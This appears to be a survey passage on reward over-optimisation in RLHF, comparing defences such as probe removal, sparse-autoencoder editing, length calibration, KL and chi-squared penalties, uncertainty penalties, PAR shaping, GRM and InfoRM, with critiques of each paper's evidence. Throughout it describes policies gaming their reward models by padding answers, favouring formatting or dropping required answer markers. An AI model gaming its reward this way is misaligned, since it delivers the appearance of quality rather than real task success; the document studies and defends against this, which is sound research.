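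Fein and colleagues classify length, uncertainty and position as tractable biases. Before the edit, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. The edit reduced that loss to about zero. Its effect on position bias, a preference for options at a particular place in a list, varied by model. On multiple-choice mathematics, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points, but Skywork Llama 8B's stayed at about 7.6.

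The edit did not fix sycophancy. A good reward model should favour agreeing with a user who is right and disagreeing with one who is wrong, but removing the probe for agreement affected both. On BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, the edit lowered how often Skywork Qwen 8B followed a user's wrong suggestion on questions it otherwise got right, from 36.5% to 16.0%. It also lowered the share of the model's mistakes that a correct suggestion fixed, from 57.0% to 16.8%. With the AllenAI model on mathematics problems, the rate of following wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, while the share of mistakes fixed by correct suggestions fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

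Fein and colleagues also class a preference for the writing style of particular language models as resistant, but the evidence is weaker. They trained a linear classifier to detect each bias from the hidden states, removed the direction it used, and trained another. For style, the first classifier had an AUC between 0.66 and 0.85, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The second scored about 0.53 for four of the five reward models, so removing one direction left little that a linear classifier could detect. This resembles the result for length more than a failure of linear editing.

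Removing the length probe lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%, and the AllenAI model lost 1.9 points. Fein and colleagues conclude that the edits do not significantly degrade accuracy, but their test ruled out only losses of more than five points, which is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the benchmark's leaderboard.

The edits can also change the scale of the rewards. Removing the uncertainty probe from one Skywork model reduced the average gap between chosen and rejected responses from 20.2 to 5.2. With the same KL coefficient, the KL penalty would be roughly four times as strong relative to the edited reward, so a policy might over-optimise less simply because it had moved less from its starting point. Best-of-n avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores.

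The length probe came from mathematics answers, and its effect on other responses depended on the reward model. On RewardBench 2, it reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07 for DeBERTa but raised it from 0.37 to 0.44 for the AllenAI model. The AllenAI model had penalised padded mathematics answers, so the probe added reward for length, even though the model already scored longer responses higher on RewardBench 2. Fein and colleagues regard this as the intended correction, but it also means that one global adjustment can reduce a bias on one set of responses and strengthen the opposite bias on another.

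### Switching off formatting features

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders in *SteerRM* to intervene in the early layers of the network. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, then reconstructs the hidden state from them. Individual features often have a recognisable meaning. For example, Sun and colleagues found one that responds to the double asterisks that mark bold type in Markdown. They used public autoencoders that other researchers had trained on Llama 3.1 8B, the base of their six main reward models. Each autoencoder has 131,072 features, of which about 34 to 50 are active at once in the layers they edited.

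SteerRM works in three steps:

1. GPT-4.1 mini writes 500 answers in Markdown and removes the markup from a copy of each, so that the two versions have the same words.
2. For every feature in the first ten layers, the researchers measure how much more active it is on the formatted version. They divide the average difference by its variance across the pairs, after rescaling both, and keep the ten features with the highest scores. This favours features that respond strongly and consistently.
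3. When the reward model scores a new response, they set those ten features to zero, reconstruct the hidden states and pass them on to the next layer.

Sun and colleagues tested SteerRM on RM-Bench with the six reward models. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on the Hard split, where style favours the incorrect answer. It fell by 5.1 points on Easy, where style favours the correct answer, and by 1.0 point on Normal, where style favours neither. Overall accuracy rose by about half a point. The models relied less on style but were no better at judging content when style favoured neither answer.

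Sun and colleagues raised one Skywork model's gain on Hard from 9.2 to 13.2 points by identifying the features from RM-Bench's own responses instead. Wang and colleagues gained a similar 14.2 points with patterning. SteerRM lost 6.9 points on Easy, compared with 14.0 for patterning, and needed no retraining, but the two methods started from different reward models.

Sun and colleagues also tried a simpler edit, subtracting the average difference between the hidden states of formatted and plain text. This lowered overall accuracy to between 47.6% and 59.5%, close to guessing. They conclude that sparse autoencoders are necessary because the average difference mixes formatting with content. But after this edit one Skywork model scored 20.8% on Easy and 81.5% on Hard, so its preference for formatting had reversed, and a weaker subtraction might have done better. Fein and colleagues also derived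 their probes from average differences and lost little accuracy. However, they edited only the last hidden state, and they removed a component of it instead of subtracting a fixed amount.

The autoencoder features also mix formatting with content. One of them responds to headings and code blocks, mostly in software instructions. When Sun and colleagues applied the features they had found in a Skywork model to Tulu 3, another reward model based on Llama, accuracy on Hard rose from 33.9% to 62.3%. But it fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on Easy and from 73.8% to 63.4% on Normal, so Tulu 3 had become worse at judging content. With 50 example pairs instead of 500, the Skywork model's gain on Hard shrank from 9.2 points to 0.8, and its accuracy on Normal fell by 4.6 points.

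In a smaller test of politeness, adding phrases such as "glad to help" to incorrect answers lowered the Skywork model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%. Switching off politeness features raised it to 66.0%, a gain of ten pairs out of 200. Sun and colleagues did not optimise a policy against any of the edited rewards. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of responses cannot in general distinguish successful removal from bias substitution or overcorrection.

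### Two ways to measure the correlation with length

Lamparth and colleagues tested calibration and mechanistic reward shaping by using the edited rewards to select answers. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct generated 64 candidates for each prompt, and each of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues studied selected one. The prompts came from AlpacaEval and from the mathematics problems in GSM8K. The researchers fitted the edits on some of these prompts and tested them on 512 others from AlpacaEval and 807 others from GSM8K.

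The pooled correlation between reward and length is calculated across the responses to all prompts together. The within-prompt correlation is calculated separately for the 64 responses to each prompt, then averaged over prompts. On AlpacaEval, calibration cut the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, while the average size of the within-prompt correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116.

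Suppose a reward model scores three answers to a factual question and three answers to a request for an explanation. A straight line fitted to all six scores against answer length rises by 0.6 for every 100 tokens, so calibration subtracts 0.6 from each score for every 100 tokens in the answer.

| Prompt | Length in tokens | Original reward | Calibrated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question | 100 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
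| Factual question | 200 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Factual question | 300 | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| Explanation | 300 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Explanation | 400 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Explanation | 500 | 3.0 | 0.0 |

The original rewards have a pooled correlation with length of 0.77, but only because the explanation prompt has longer answers and higher scores. Within each prompt, the correlation is zero. Calibration reduces the pooled correlation to zero by penalising length within each prompt, where the correlation becomes −0.98.

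Best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt, so the difference between the prompts never affected its choice. Before calibration, it would choose the middle answer to each prompt, but the new penalty would make it choose the shortest. The higher scores for the explanation may be arbitrary, because pairwise comparisons don't determine the constant added to every score for a prompt. A pooled fit can therefore mistake arbitrary constants for a length bias. Subtracting each prompt's average reward and average length before fitting would avoid this error.

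### What the edits did to the selected answers

The table gives each reward model's within-prompt correlations on AlpacaEval. It also gives length-controlled win rates for answers chosen with the edited reward against those chosen with the original, so 50% means no change.

| Reward model | Correlation, original | Correlation, calibrated | Correlation, probe removed | Win rate, calibrated | Win rate, probe removed |
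|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Removing the probe improved the answers chosen by four of the five reward models and worsened those chosen by the AllenAI model. It also moved the correlation between reward and answer length towards zero for all five. Calibration reversed the sign of this correlation for all three Skywork models, so they favoured shorter answers. Calibration also significantly lowered the win rate for two reward models and raised it slightly for two others.

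The within-prompt correlation is more relevant to best-of-n, but it does not predict the win rates well. After the probe was removed, the AllenAI model had almost no correlation but the lowest win rate in the table. The smallest Skywork model had the strongest correlation after calibration, yet its win rate rose. Removing the preference for length evidently also changed how the models judged other properties of the answers, or removed some useful information about quality.

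On GSM8K, calibration raised the average size of the within-prompt correlation from 0.076 to 0.096, and this time every calibrated model favoured longer answers. This may be because harder problems have longer solutions that are more often wrong. Length would then correlate with low reward in the pooled fit, and calibration would add reward to longer answers to compensate. Removing the probe reduced the average correlation to 0.007.

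The effect on correct answers was small. Accuracy averaged 62.1% with the original rewards, 61.2% with calibration and 62.8% with the probe removed. Two reward models account for most of these differences. DeBERTa's accuracy rose from 32.8% to 36.4% when the researchers removed the probe, while the AllenAI model's fell from 71.5% to 67.9% with calibration. No other accuracy changed by more than 0.6 points.

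The AlpacaEval differences are also small, and the significance tests may make them look more certain than they are. A win rate of 50.4% is reported as significantly different from 50%, which requires a standard error of about 0.2 points. If each of the 512 prompts produced an independent win or loss, the standard error would be 2.2 points, although ties and graded verdicts can make it smaller. The adjustment for length is also imperfect, so a reward model that selects longer or shorter answers can change its length-controlled win rate even if the quality of the answers stays the same.

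The comparison may have favoured the probe. Fein, Lamparth and Mykel Kochenderfer wrote both the paper that introduced mechanistic reward shaping and the paper that re-evaluated it. For AlpacaEval, they built new probes from the two longest and two shortest of the 64 answers to each prompt, which matches how best-of-n selects an answer. They fitted calibration to the pooled responses, as Huang and colleagues designed it, and left its strength at the default of 1 for every reward model. A lower strength might have avoided some of the reversals. Huang and colleagues also chose this default, but they intended developers to adjust it when longer answers are better on average.

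These results also do not contradict the gains that Huang and colleagues found with DPO. Their reward models had a strong length bias, whereas the developers of the four newer models here had already tried to remove it. In the re-evaluation, calibration did reduce the within-prompt correlation for DeBERTa, which had the strongest original bias. A developer could therefore measure that correlation first and calibrate only where it is large.

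All 64 candidates came from one language model with a billion parameters, and selecting the best of them corresponds to a divergence of only about 3.2 nats. A stronger policy, or one trained against the edited rewards, might exploit them differently. In a separate training run, a length penalty made the policy overconfident, but Lamparth and colleagues did not measure whether the selected answers had also changed in features other than length. The lower win rates could therefore reflect either overcorrection or bias substitution.

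## Conservative objectives

A conservative objective penalises the policy for moving towards responses that the reward model is likely to score wrongly, without correcting the reward model's mistakes. It protects the policy only if the penalty is high for the responses that are actually scored wrongly.

### Reward scale and the KL penalty

Multiplying every reward by c has the same effect as dividing the KL coefficient β by c:

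E[c × r] − β KL = c × (E[r] − (β/c) KL)

The factor c outside the brackets does not change which policy is best, so an edit that shrinks the score differences also makes training more conservative. Removing the uncertainty probe shrank these differences for one Skywork model.

If length and the rest of the score vary independently, subtracting only a length bonus doesn't change how strongly the optimal policy favours the rest. But some training code divides rewards by their standard deviation. If the bonus made up half the variance, this step makes the remaining differences 41% larger than they would have been with the bonus included, so training pushes the policy harder to exploit any other errors in the reward. Lamparth and colleagues define a version of feature removal that corrects for scale. Experimenters could also train on each reward with several values of β and compare policies that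 have moved equally far from the starting policy.

### When a small divergence is not safe

A policy close to the reference policy should mostly produce familiar responses, on which the reward model is fairly accurate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this protection can fail completely if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail. A quantity X is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

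e^(tx) × P(X > x) → ∞ for every t > 0

If the reference policy's rewards have such a tail, then for any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy exceeds the target and stays within the limit. The policy constructed in the proof copies the reference policy, except that it produces responses scoring above a threshold t with probability c/t. These responses add at least about c to the average reward. As t rises, they become so rare that the divergence falls to zero.

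Suppose, for example, that the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, and let c = 10.

| Threshold t | Chance under the reference policy | Chance under the new policy | Gain in average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1% | 15 | 0.15 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 nats |

If the chance were e^(−t) instead, which is a light tail, the same construction would cost about 10 nats at either threshold.

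The extreme responses need not be good, and the new policy's other responses are the same as before. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average therefore stays near the reference policy's level while the proxy reward grows without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. But they also proved that lowering β raises the true reward without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward is light-tailed but has no upper limit.

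To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, which means a light tail. Its scores for random token strings were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would diverge by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it cannot rule out rare, extreme errors.

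Over-optimisation happens anyway, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the true reward. In one of their examples, true rewards are normally distributed and the reward model makes errors only on responses with a true reward between −1 and 1. These errors are normally distributed with mean zero. Because they vary more than the true rewards do, almost all very high scores go to responses in this range. Kwa and colleagues say that the average true reward approaches 0 as selection becomes stricter. It should approach 1, since better responses within the range are still more likely to pass the threshold, but in both cases stricter selection eventually stops improving the responses. A preference for length would also make the errors depend on the true reward if padding made responses worse, and it could do harm even if the errors were not heavy-tailed.

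### The chi-squared penalty

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed replacing KL with a divergence that grows much faster when the policy favours rare responses:

χ² = E[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] − 1

Like the KL divergence, the χ² divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, but it uses the probability ratio instead of its logarithm. A response that the policy has made 1,000 times as likely contributes 6.9 to the KL average and about 1,000 to the χ² average. For the two policies in the table above, χ² is about 100,000 and 100 million, so it increases from the first policy to the second, while KL decreases.

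The penalty comes with a guarantee, which follows from a standard inequality. If a quantity has standard deviation σ under the reference policy, its average can rise by at most σ√χ² under the new one. Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation r under the reference policy. With both rewards measured in standard deviations, the part of the proxy that the true reward does not predict has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). That part can rise by at most √((1 − r²) χ²), and any further gain in the proxy must come with a gain in the true reward:

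true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)] / r

This holds for any kind of error, including a length bias, as long as the policy only produces responses that the reference policy could also produce. Its weakness is that r is unknown, because measuring r requires the true reward. A length bias also lowers r.

For best-of-n, the guarantee requires a higher correlation r as n grows. If scores have no ties, χ² for best-of-n is n²/(2n − 1) − 1, or roughly n/2. With normally distributed scores, choosing the best of 4 raises the proxy by 1.03 standard deviations, and improvement is guaranteed if r is above 0.42. For the best of 64, r must be above 0.91. If both rewards are normally distributed, these correlations correspond to ranking 64% and 86% of random pairs correctly. A reward model that ranks fewer than 86% of pairs correctly may still improve the answers at n = 64, but the inequality does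 not guarantee it.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the chi-squared penalty with KL in a gold-model experiment. They trained policies with several penalty strengths, using five random seeds for each, and reported the median gold score at the best strength. It was 16.94 with chi-squared and 16.81 with KL, compared with 16.37 for the starting policy and 9.16 for a policy trained with no penalty. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a penalty. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the standard deviation across the KL runs (0.27). Choosing the best strength required gold scores, which a developer would not have. Chi-squared performed well over a wider range of strengths than KL, so its strength is easier to choose without gold scores.

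The same paper argues for measuring divergence over the situations a policy reaches as well as the choices it makes in each. For single replies, this is equivalent to measuring divergence over choices alone. In a simulation of insulin dosing, penalising only changes in choices never improved on the starting policy, because small changes in dose led to very different glucose levels.

### Subtracting uncertainty from the score

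Both divergences depend only on how likely the responses are. Pessimistic methods instead lower a response's score where the reward model seems uncertain, as the variance penalty for ensembles does. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimated uncertainty with a single reward model:

1. They took the hidden state that one layer of the frozen reward model computes for each response.
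2. They trained a smaller network to predict that hidden state, using answers sampled from the language model itself.
3. For each new answer, they measured the squared prediction error and subtracted a multiple of it from the reward.

The small network predicts well on answers like those it has seen and badly on unusual ones, so its error indicates how unfamiliar an answer is. Penalising this error reverses an exploration technique from reinforcement learning that rewards an agent for reaching states where its predictions fail. The penalty takes about as much compute as the reward.

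Yu and colleagues sampled up to n = 512 answers per question from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and selected one. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K questions, so the two harder sets, MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, tested it on unfamiliar prompts. The table gives the share of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, n = 512 | MATH-500, best n | MATH-500, n = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best n | BigBench-Hard, n = 512 |
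|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

The penalty greatly reduced over-optimisation on GSM8K and BigBench-Hard. On both harder sets, however, ignoring the reward and choosing the most typical answer gave the best results. Even on GSM8K, adding the reward to the penalty improved accuracy by less than one percentage point at n = 512. The experiment is therefore better evidence that typical answers are often correct than that the penalty repaired the reward.

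Formatting may explain part of the gain. The prompt asked for the final number after a special marker. In one example, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long and wrong and lacked the marker, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place. Yu and colleagues attribute the answer's high prediction error mainly to the missing marker. Verbose answers were also unusual on this task, so the penalty happened to discourage them. It would not do so if the language model usually wrote long answers.

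A larger predictor matched the hidden states more closely but gave lower accuracy, apparently because it could also reproduce the hidden states of unusual answers. Predicting the output of a randomly initialised network, the usual choice in exploration, gave at most 74.9% accuracy at n = 512, compared with 81.0% for predicting the reward model's own hidden states.

A confidence interval is another way to estimate uncertainty. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, treat the reward as a weighted sum of fixed features and derive an interval for each answer's reward. Their version of best-of-n chooses the answer with the highest lower bound. The interval narrows as the reward model learns from more comparisons. If annotators consistently prefer longer answers for their length, the interval narrows around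 a reward that includes that preference.

### Pessimism in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains no separate reward model, but its policy can still over-optimise. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) introduces PEPO, which divides the comparisons into separate subsets and trains one policy on each with a slightly modified DPO loss. PEPO then applies the worst-case rule for ensembles to these policies by giving each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any of them assigns it, after adjusting for differences in scale.

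The amount of data PEPO needs provably depends on how well the data cover the responses of one good policy, whereas ordinary DPO needs coverage of every policy it might learn. Unlike earlier methods with similar guarantees, PEPO does not require even approximate knowledge of the distribution that the dataset's responses came from. However, the proof applies to a finite table of prompts and responses, and the bound grows with the number of possible responses, so it is far too loose to estimate how many comparisons a developer needs for free-form text.

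On AlpacaEval 2, the win rate of ordinary DPO against the starting model rose for a few epochs and then fell, while PEPO's levelled off. When trained from a Llama model, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons at its best epoch, and a version of DPO with a chi-squared penalty won 70.7% at its best. For Mistral, the figures were 87.2% and 82.8%. Two or three subsets of the data were enough, and using more could reduce performance because each policy then learned from less data. All the subsets come from the same annotators, so the policies would share any preference for longer responses.

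### A claim that conservatism backfires

Developers sometimes train a policy on fixed preference data before optimising it against a reward model. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (*Pessimism's Paradox*, 2026) argue that making the first stage more conservative makes the second stage worse. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by DPO with β set to 0.31, 1.0 or 2.38. They then optimised each version against the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models on GSM8K questions, using accuracy as the true reward.

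To measure over-optimisation, they divided the proxy reward and the accuracy by their starting values, subtracted the scaled accuracy from the scaled reward, and added up the positive differences over the run. From the least to the most conservative start, the totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, so the highest was 4.7 times the lowest. They suggest that a high β makes the policy's output less varied, so that it concentrates on a narrow set of responses on which the reward models disagree, and the second stage exploits that disagreement.

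The evidence is weak. It comes from only three values of β, and three results in random order would rise with β by chance one time in six. The second stage also used a KL coefficient that increased with β, so the runs differed in more than how they started. Output entropy, a measure of variety, was almost the same for all three policies, at 0.81 to 0.82, and the most conservative policy's output became slightly more varied during the second stage. The derivation in the paper's appendix has entropy rising with β, which is the opposite of the proposition it is meant to prove.

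The damage measure is also a problem. The difference was negative for most of training, and in the least conservative run it fell to about −3 million. A starting accuracy of zero would produce a number of that size, because the formula would then divide by only the tiny constant it adds to avoid dividing by zero. If that happened, the least conservative run got a low damage score largely because of how its starting accuracy was measured. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they need more values of β and more model families. Testing the two stages together is still reasonable, because a penalty in the first stage does not directly limit the second.

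### Flattening high scores

Reward shaping changes how much each additional point of reward counts. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, recommend a reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), trains the policy on

shaped reward = σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the probability that an annotator would prefer the policy's response to the reference response. It lies between 0 and 1. When the two scores are equal, an extra point of reward adds to the shaped reward at a rate of 0.25. When the policy's response is six points ahead, the rate is 0.0025.

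A bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart. Fu and colleagues emphasise that it also helps the critic, the network that PPO trains to predict future reward. Very large rewards make the critic's predictions unstable, which leads to overly large policy updates.

A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained with PPO, and the language model DeepSeek-V3 judged the results against the starting policy on AlpacaEval 2.

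| Reward used in training | Length-controlled win rate | Average response length |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 50.0% | 899 |
| Unshaped | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Standardised by running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

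Clipping probably failed because its limits follow the running average, so the upper limit rises as the policy's scores rise. In a separate test, a fixed upper limit did reduce over-optimisation.

Some of the improvement may come from making the reward smaller relative to the KL penalty. PAR's slope is never above 0.25, so with the same β its KL penalty is at least four times as strong relative to the reward. Dividing by the range of scores also shrinks the reward if that range is wide. Fu and colleagues found that raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate with the unshaped reward. PAR helped less with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that has no critic. Fu and colleagues take this as support for their explanation, but GRPO usually divides rewards by their standard deviation among answers to the same prompt, which would cancel most of a change in scale.

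PAR does not change which of two answers to a prompt scores higher, so it makes no difference to best-of-n. In reinforcement learning, it weakens the incentive to pad answers but does not remove it. Suppose a concise answer scores 2, a padded one scores 3 and the reference response scores 1. PAR reduces the padded answer's lead from 1 to 0.15. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy then multiplies the odds of the padded answer over the concise one by 4.5 instead of 22,000. In the experiment, the policy trained with PAR still wrote answers a third longer than the starting policy's.

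### Padding that looks ordinary

Suppose 30% of the reference policy's answers contain padding, and the reward model gives padded answers an undeserved half point. With β = 0.1 and everything else equal, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of padding by e⁵, or about 148, and pads 98% of its answers. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is only 1.1 nats, about the same as choosing the best of seven answers. The chi-squared divergence is also small, at 2.2.

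A penalty for uncertainty would probably not help either. Yu and colleagues train their predictor on the policy's samples. Almost a third of these would contain padding, so the predictor would learn to predict it well. If the members of an ensemble had all learned the same preference for length, they would all add the extra half point, so their scores would not differ on it.

A developer could keep padding below 40% by raising β to about 1.13, but the penalty would then restrain real improvements just as much as padding. An answer that deserved an extra half point for accuracy would become only 1.6 times as likely relative to the alternatives, down from 148 times before the increase.

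Conservative objectives do discourage more extreme padding. An answer three times as long as anything the reference policy normally writes is improbable and unfamiliar, so either kind of penalty should lower its value. But before answers get that long, the policy may already have made nearly all of them as long as the reference policy's longest ordinary ones.

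## Experiments that compare the defences directly

An ensemble cannot detect a preference for length that all its members share, and a KL penalty does little against padding that the reference policy already produces. To learn how much each defence helps in practice, researchers have to optimise the same policy under several defences and measure the results in the same way. In each comparison below, the researchers tested a method they had introduced themselves, so none is a neutral test of all three defences.

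Most of these comparisons use reward models that learn to ignore irrelevant information in general, rather than removing a named feature such as length. InfoRM does this with an information bottleneck. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRM, which is trained to keep generating text while it learns to score it, so that it retains more of what the original language model had learned. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) introduced BNRM, which represents each response as a list of non-negative factors, most of them near zero. The reward is a weighted sum of these factors. The weights are also non-negative and mostly near zero, so training can switch off a factor that is misleading across the whole dataset.

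| Experiment | Defences | Reward models and policy | Optimiser | Evaluator | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues, 2023 | Ensembles, KL penalty, both together | 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters; policy 1.4 billion | PPO | 7-billion gold model | A KL coefficient of 0.01 stopped over-optimisation with a conservative ensemble; a single model needed 0.2 |
| Miao and colleagues, 2024 | InfoRM, ensemble, KL penalty | 70 million to 1.4 billion; policy 1.4 billion | PPO | 7-billion gold model | Gold score kept rising with InfoRM; it rose and fell with an ordinary model and no penalty |
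| Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024 | GRM, ensembles of three | 2 and 7 billion; policy 2 billion | Best-of-n; PPO without a KL penalty | 7-billion gold model | Gold score kept rising with GRM; ensembles helped less |
| *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, 2025 | InfoRM with and without a penalty on unusual answers | Four language models | PPO | GPT-4 | The penalty improved on InfoRM alone |
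| Duan and colleagues, 2026 | BNRM, InfoRM, GRM, ensemble of three | 2 billion; no policy | None | Preference labels | BNRM and InfoRM were more accurate than the ensemble |

The first three experiments are now mainly of historical interest because their policies had at most 2 billion parameters. Duan and colleagues also trained policies with 8 billion parameters, but they did not test the ensemble at that size.

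### GRM against ensembles

The scoring layer that turns a language model into a reward model usually starts with random weights. Training the whole model then adapts the other layers to that random layer, which can damage useful features. Yang, Ding and colleagues saw this with a small dataset of 8,000 comparisons. Training the whole model gave 65.1% accuracy on HHH-Alignment, a set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, while freezing the language model and training only a new scoring layer gave 68.8%.

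GRM keeps the original text-producing layer next to the scoring layer and trains both:

loss = (1 − α) × ranking loss + α × text loss

In the default version α is 0.01, and the text loss falls as the model gives the chosen response a higher probability. The researchers motivate this term by imagining a reward model that trains against an adversary:

ranking loss + γ × max over policies of [E[r] − β KL]

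The second part is large when some policy can get high rewards while staying close to the reference policy, so training the reward model to minimise the sum penalises such rewards. However, GRM replaces the adversary's optimal policy with a separate text-producing layer, so the derivation explains the idea but does not guarantee that it works.

The researchers used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to label 20,000 pairs of responses, then trained GRM, an ordinary reward model and ensembles on those labels. They used each to select from up to 405 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, a divergence of about 5 nats. The gold and proxy scores both rose throughout with GRM, but with some of the alternatives the gold score levelled off or fell beyond 4 nats (roughly 150 answers) while the proxy score kept rising. For reward models of 7 billion parameters, the gold score ended about 1.5 above its starting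 value with GRM and 0.5 above it with the ordinary model. Ensembles made selection more robust, especially when they used the lowest of their three scores, but they did not match GRM.

PPO exploited the reward models more strongly. Gold scores under the alternatives began to fall early in training, while under GRM they rose with the proxy score. With a quarter of the labels flipped, GRM's gold score still peaked above 1.0 and did not drop much afterwards.

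The best-of-n comparison is fair in one respect, because all methods choose from the same number of answers and so operate at the same nominal distance from the reference policy. The PPO comparison is harder to interpret. It used no KL penalty, so a reward model could not look safer just because its scores were small relative to the penalty. But the ensembles that Coste and colleagues tested worked best with a small KL penalty, and this experiment does not show whether GRM beats an ensemble used that way.

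Using three ensemble members instead of five was probably a smaller handicap. If the correlation between members' errors is 0.5, three members are equivalent to 1.5 independent models, compared with 1.7 for five.

The amount of data may matter more. Yang, Ding and colleagues also measured accuracy on fixed comparisons after training on 40,000 and 400,000 pairs. The table gives GRM's lead, in percentage points, over an ensemble that averages three scores.

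| Test | Reward model size | Lead with 40,000 pairs | Lead with 400,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs from the training source | 2 billion | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| HHH-Alignment | 2 billion | 6.5 | 3.0 |
| MT-Bench (human judgements of chatbots) | 2 billion | 1.9 | −0.3 |
| RewardBench | 2 billion | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| RewardBench | 7 billion | 9.1 | 1.0 |

GRM's lead shrank on every test. The policy-optimisation experiments used only 20,000 pairs, a size at which GRM's advantage was probably largest, so a developer with much more data might see a smaller difference. GRM still takes less compute to train than an ensemble. A 2-billion-parameter reward model took about 30 GPU hours to train on 40,000 pairs, so an ensemble of three would take about 90.

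The choice of gold model may also have helped GRM. The gold model's name indicates that it was trained from Mistral 7B Instruct, as the 7-billion-parameter proxies were. GRM preserves more of the starting model's features than ordinary training does, so its scores could agree more often with those of a gold model trained from the same starting point. This might partly explain why GRM's advantage was larger at 7 billion parameters than at 2 billion. Repeating the experiment with a gold model from another family would test this.

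### InfoRM in other researchers' experiments

Miao and colleagues compared the widest range of defences in a single experiment. They tested InfoRM against an ensemble like Coste and colleagues' and against an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty. They also repeated the reinforcement learning on Flan, a collection of prompts unlike those in the reward models' training data. On helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 rated the InfoRM policy's answers above those from the alternatives.

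Other researchers have since used InfoRM as a baseline for their own methods, which provides a partial check on these results.

| Who ran InfoRM | Measure | Ordinary reward model | InfoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | Gold score during PPO | Rose, then fell | Kept rising |
| Li and colleagues | Average accuracy on nine benchmarks after PPO | 63.3% | 62.8% |
| Duan and colleagues | Accuracy on HHH-Alignment, no policy | 70.3% | 83.9% |
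| Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* | Correct answers to mathematics problems after PPO | 67.8% | 48.0% |

The starting policy in the last experiment solved 66.9% of the problems, so training against InfoRM made it much worse. InfoRM's reward kept diverging from the share of correct answers, a pattern that Miao and colleagues had designed InfoRM to prevent. As PPO progressed, the policy increasingly wrote incomplete solutions without the required box around the final answer, so the marking program often had no answer to read.

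One possible explanation is that an information bottleneck discards whatever does not help to predict the labels. If the correct and incorrect solutions in the training pairs usually both had a boxed answer, the box would not predict which solution was preferred. InfoRM could then discard it, and the policy would lose no reward by leaving it out. Yang, Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

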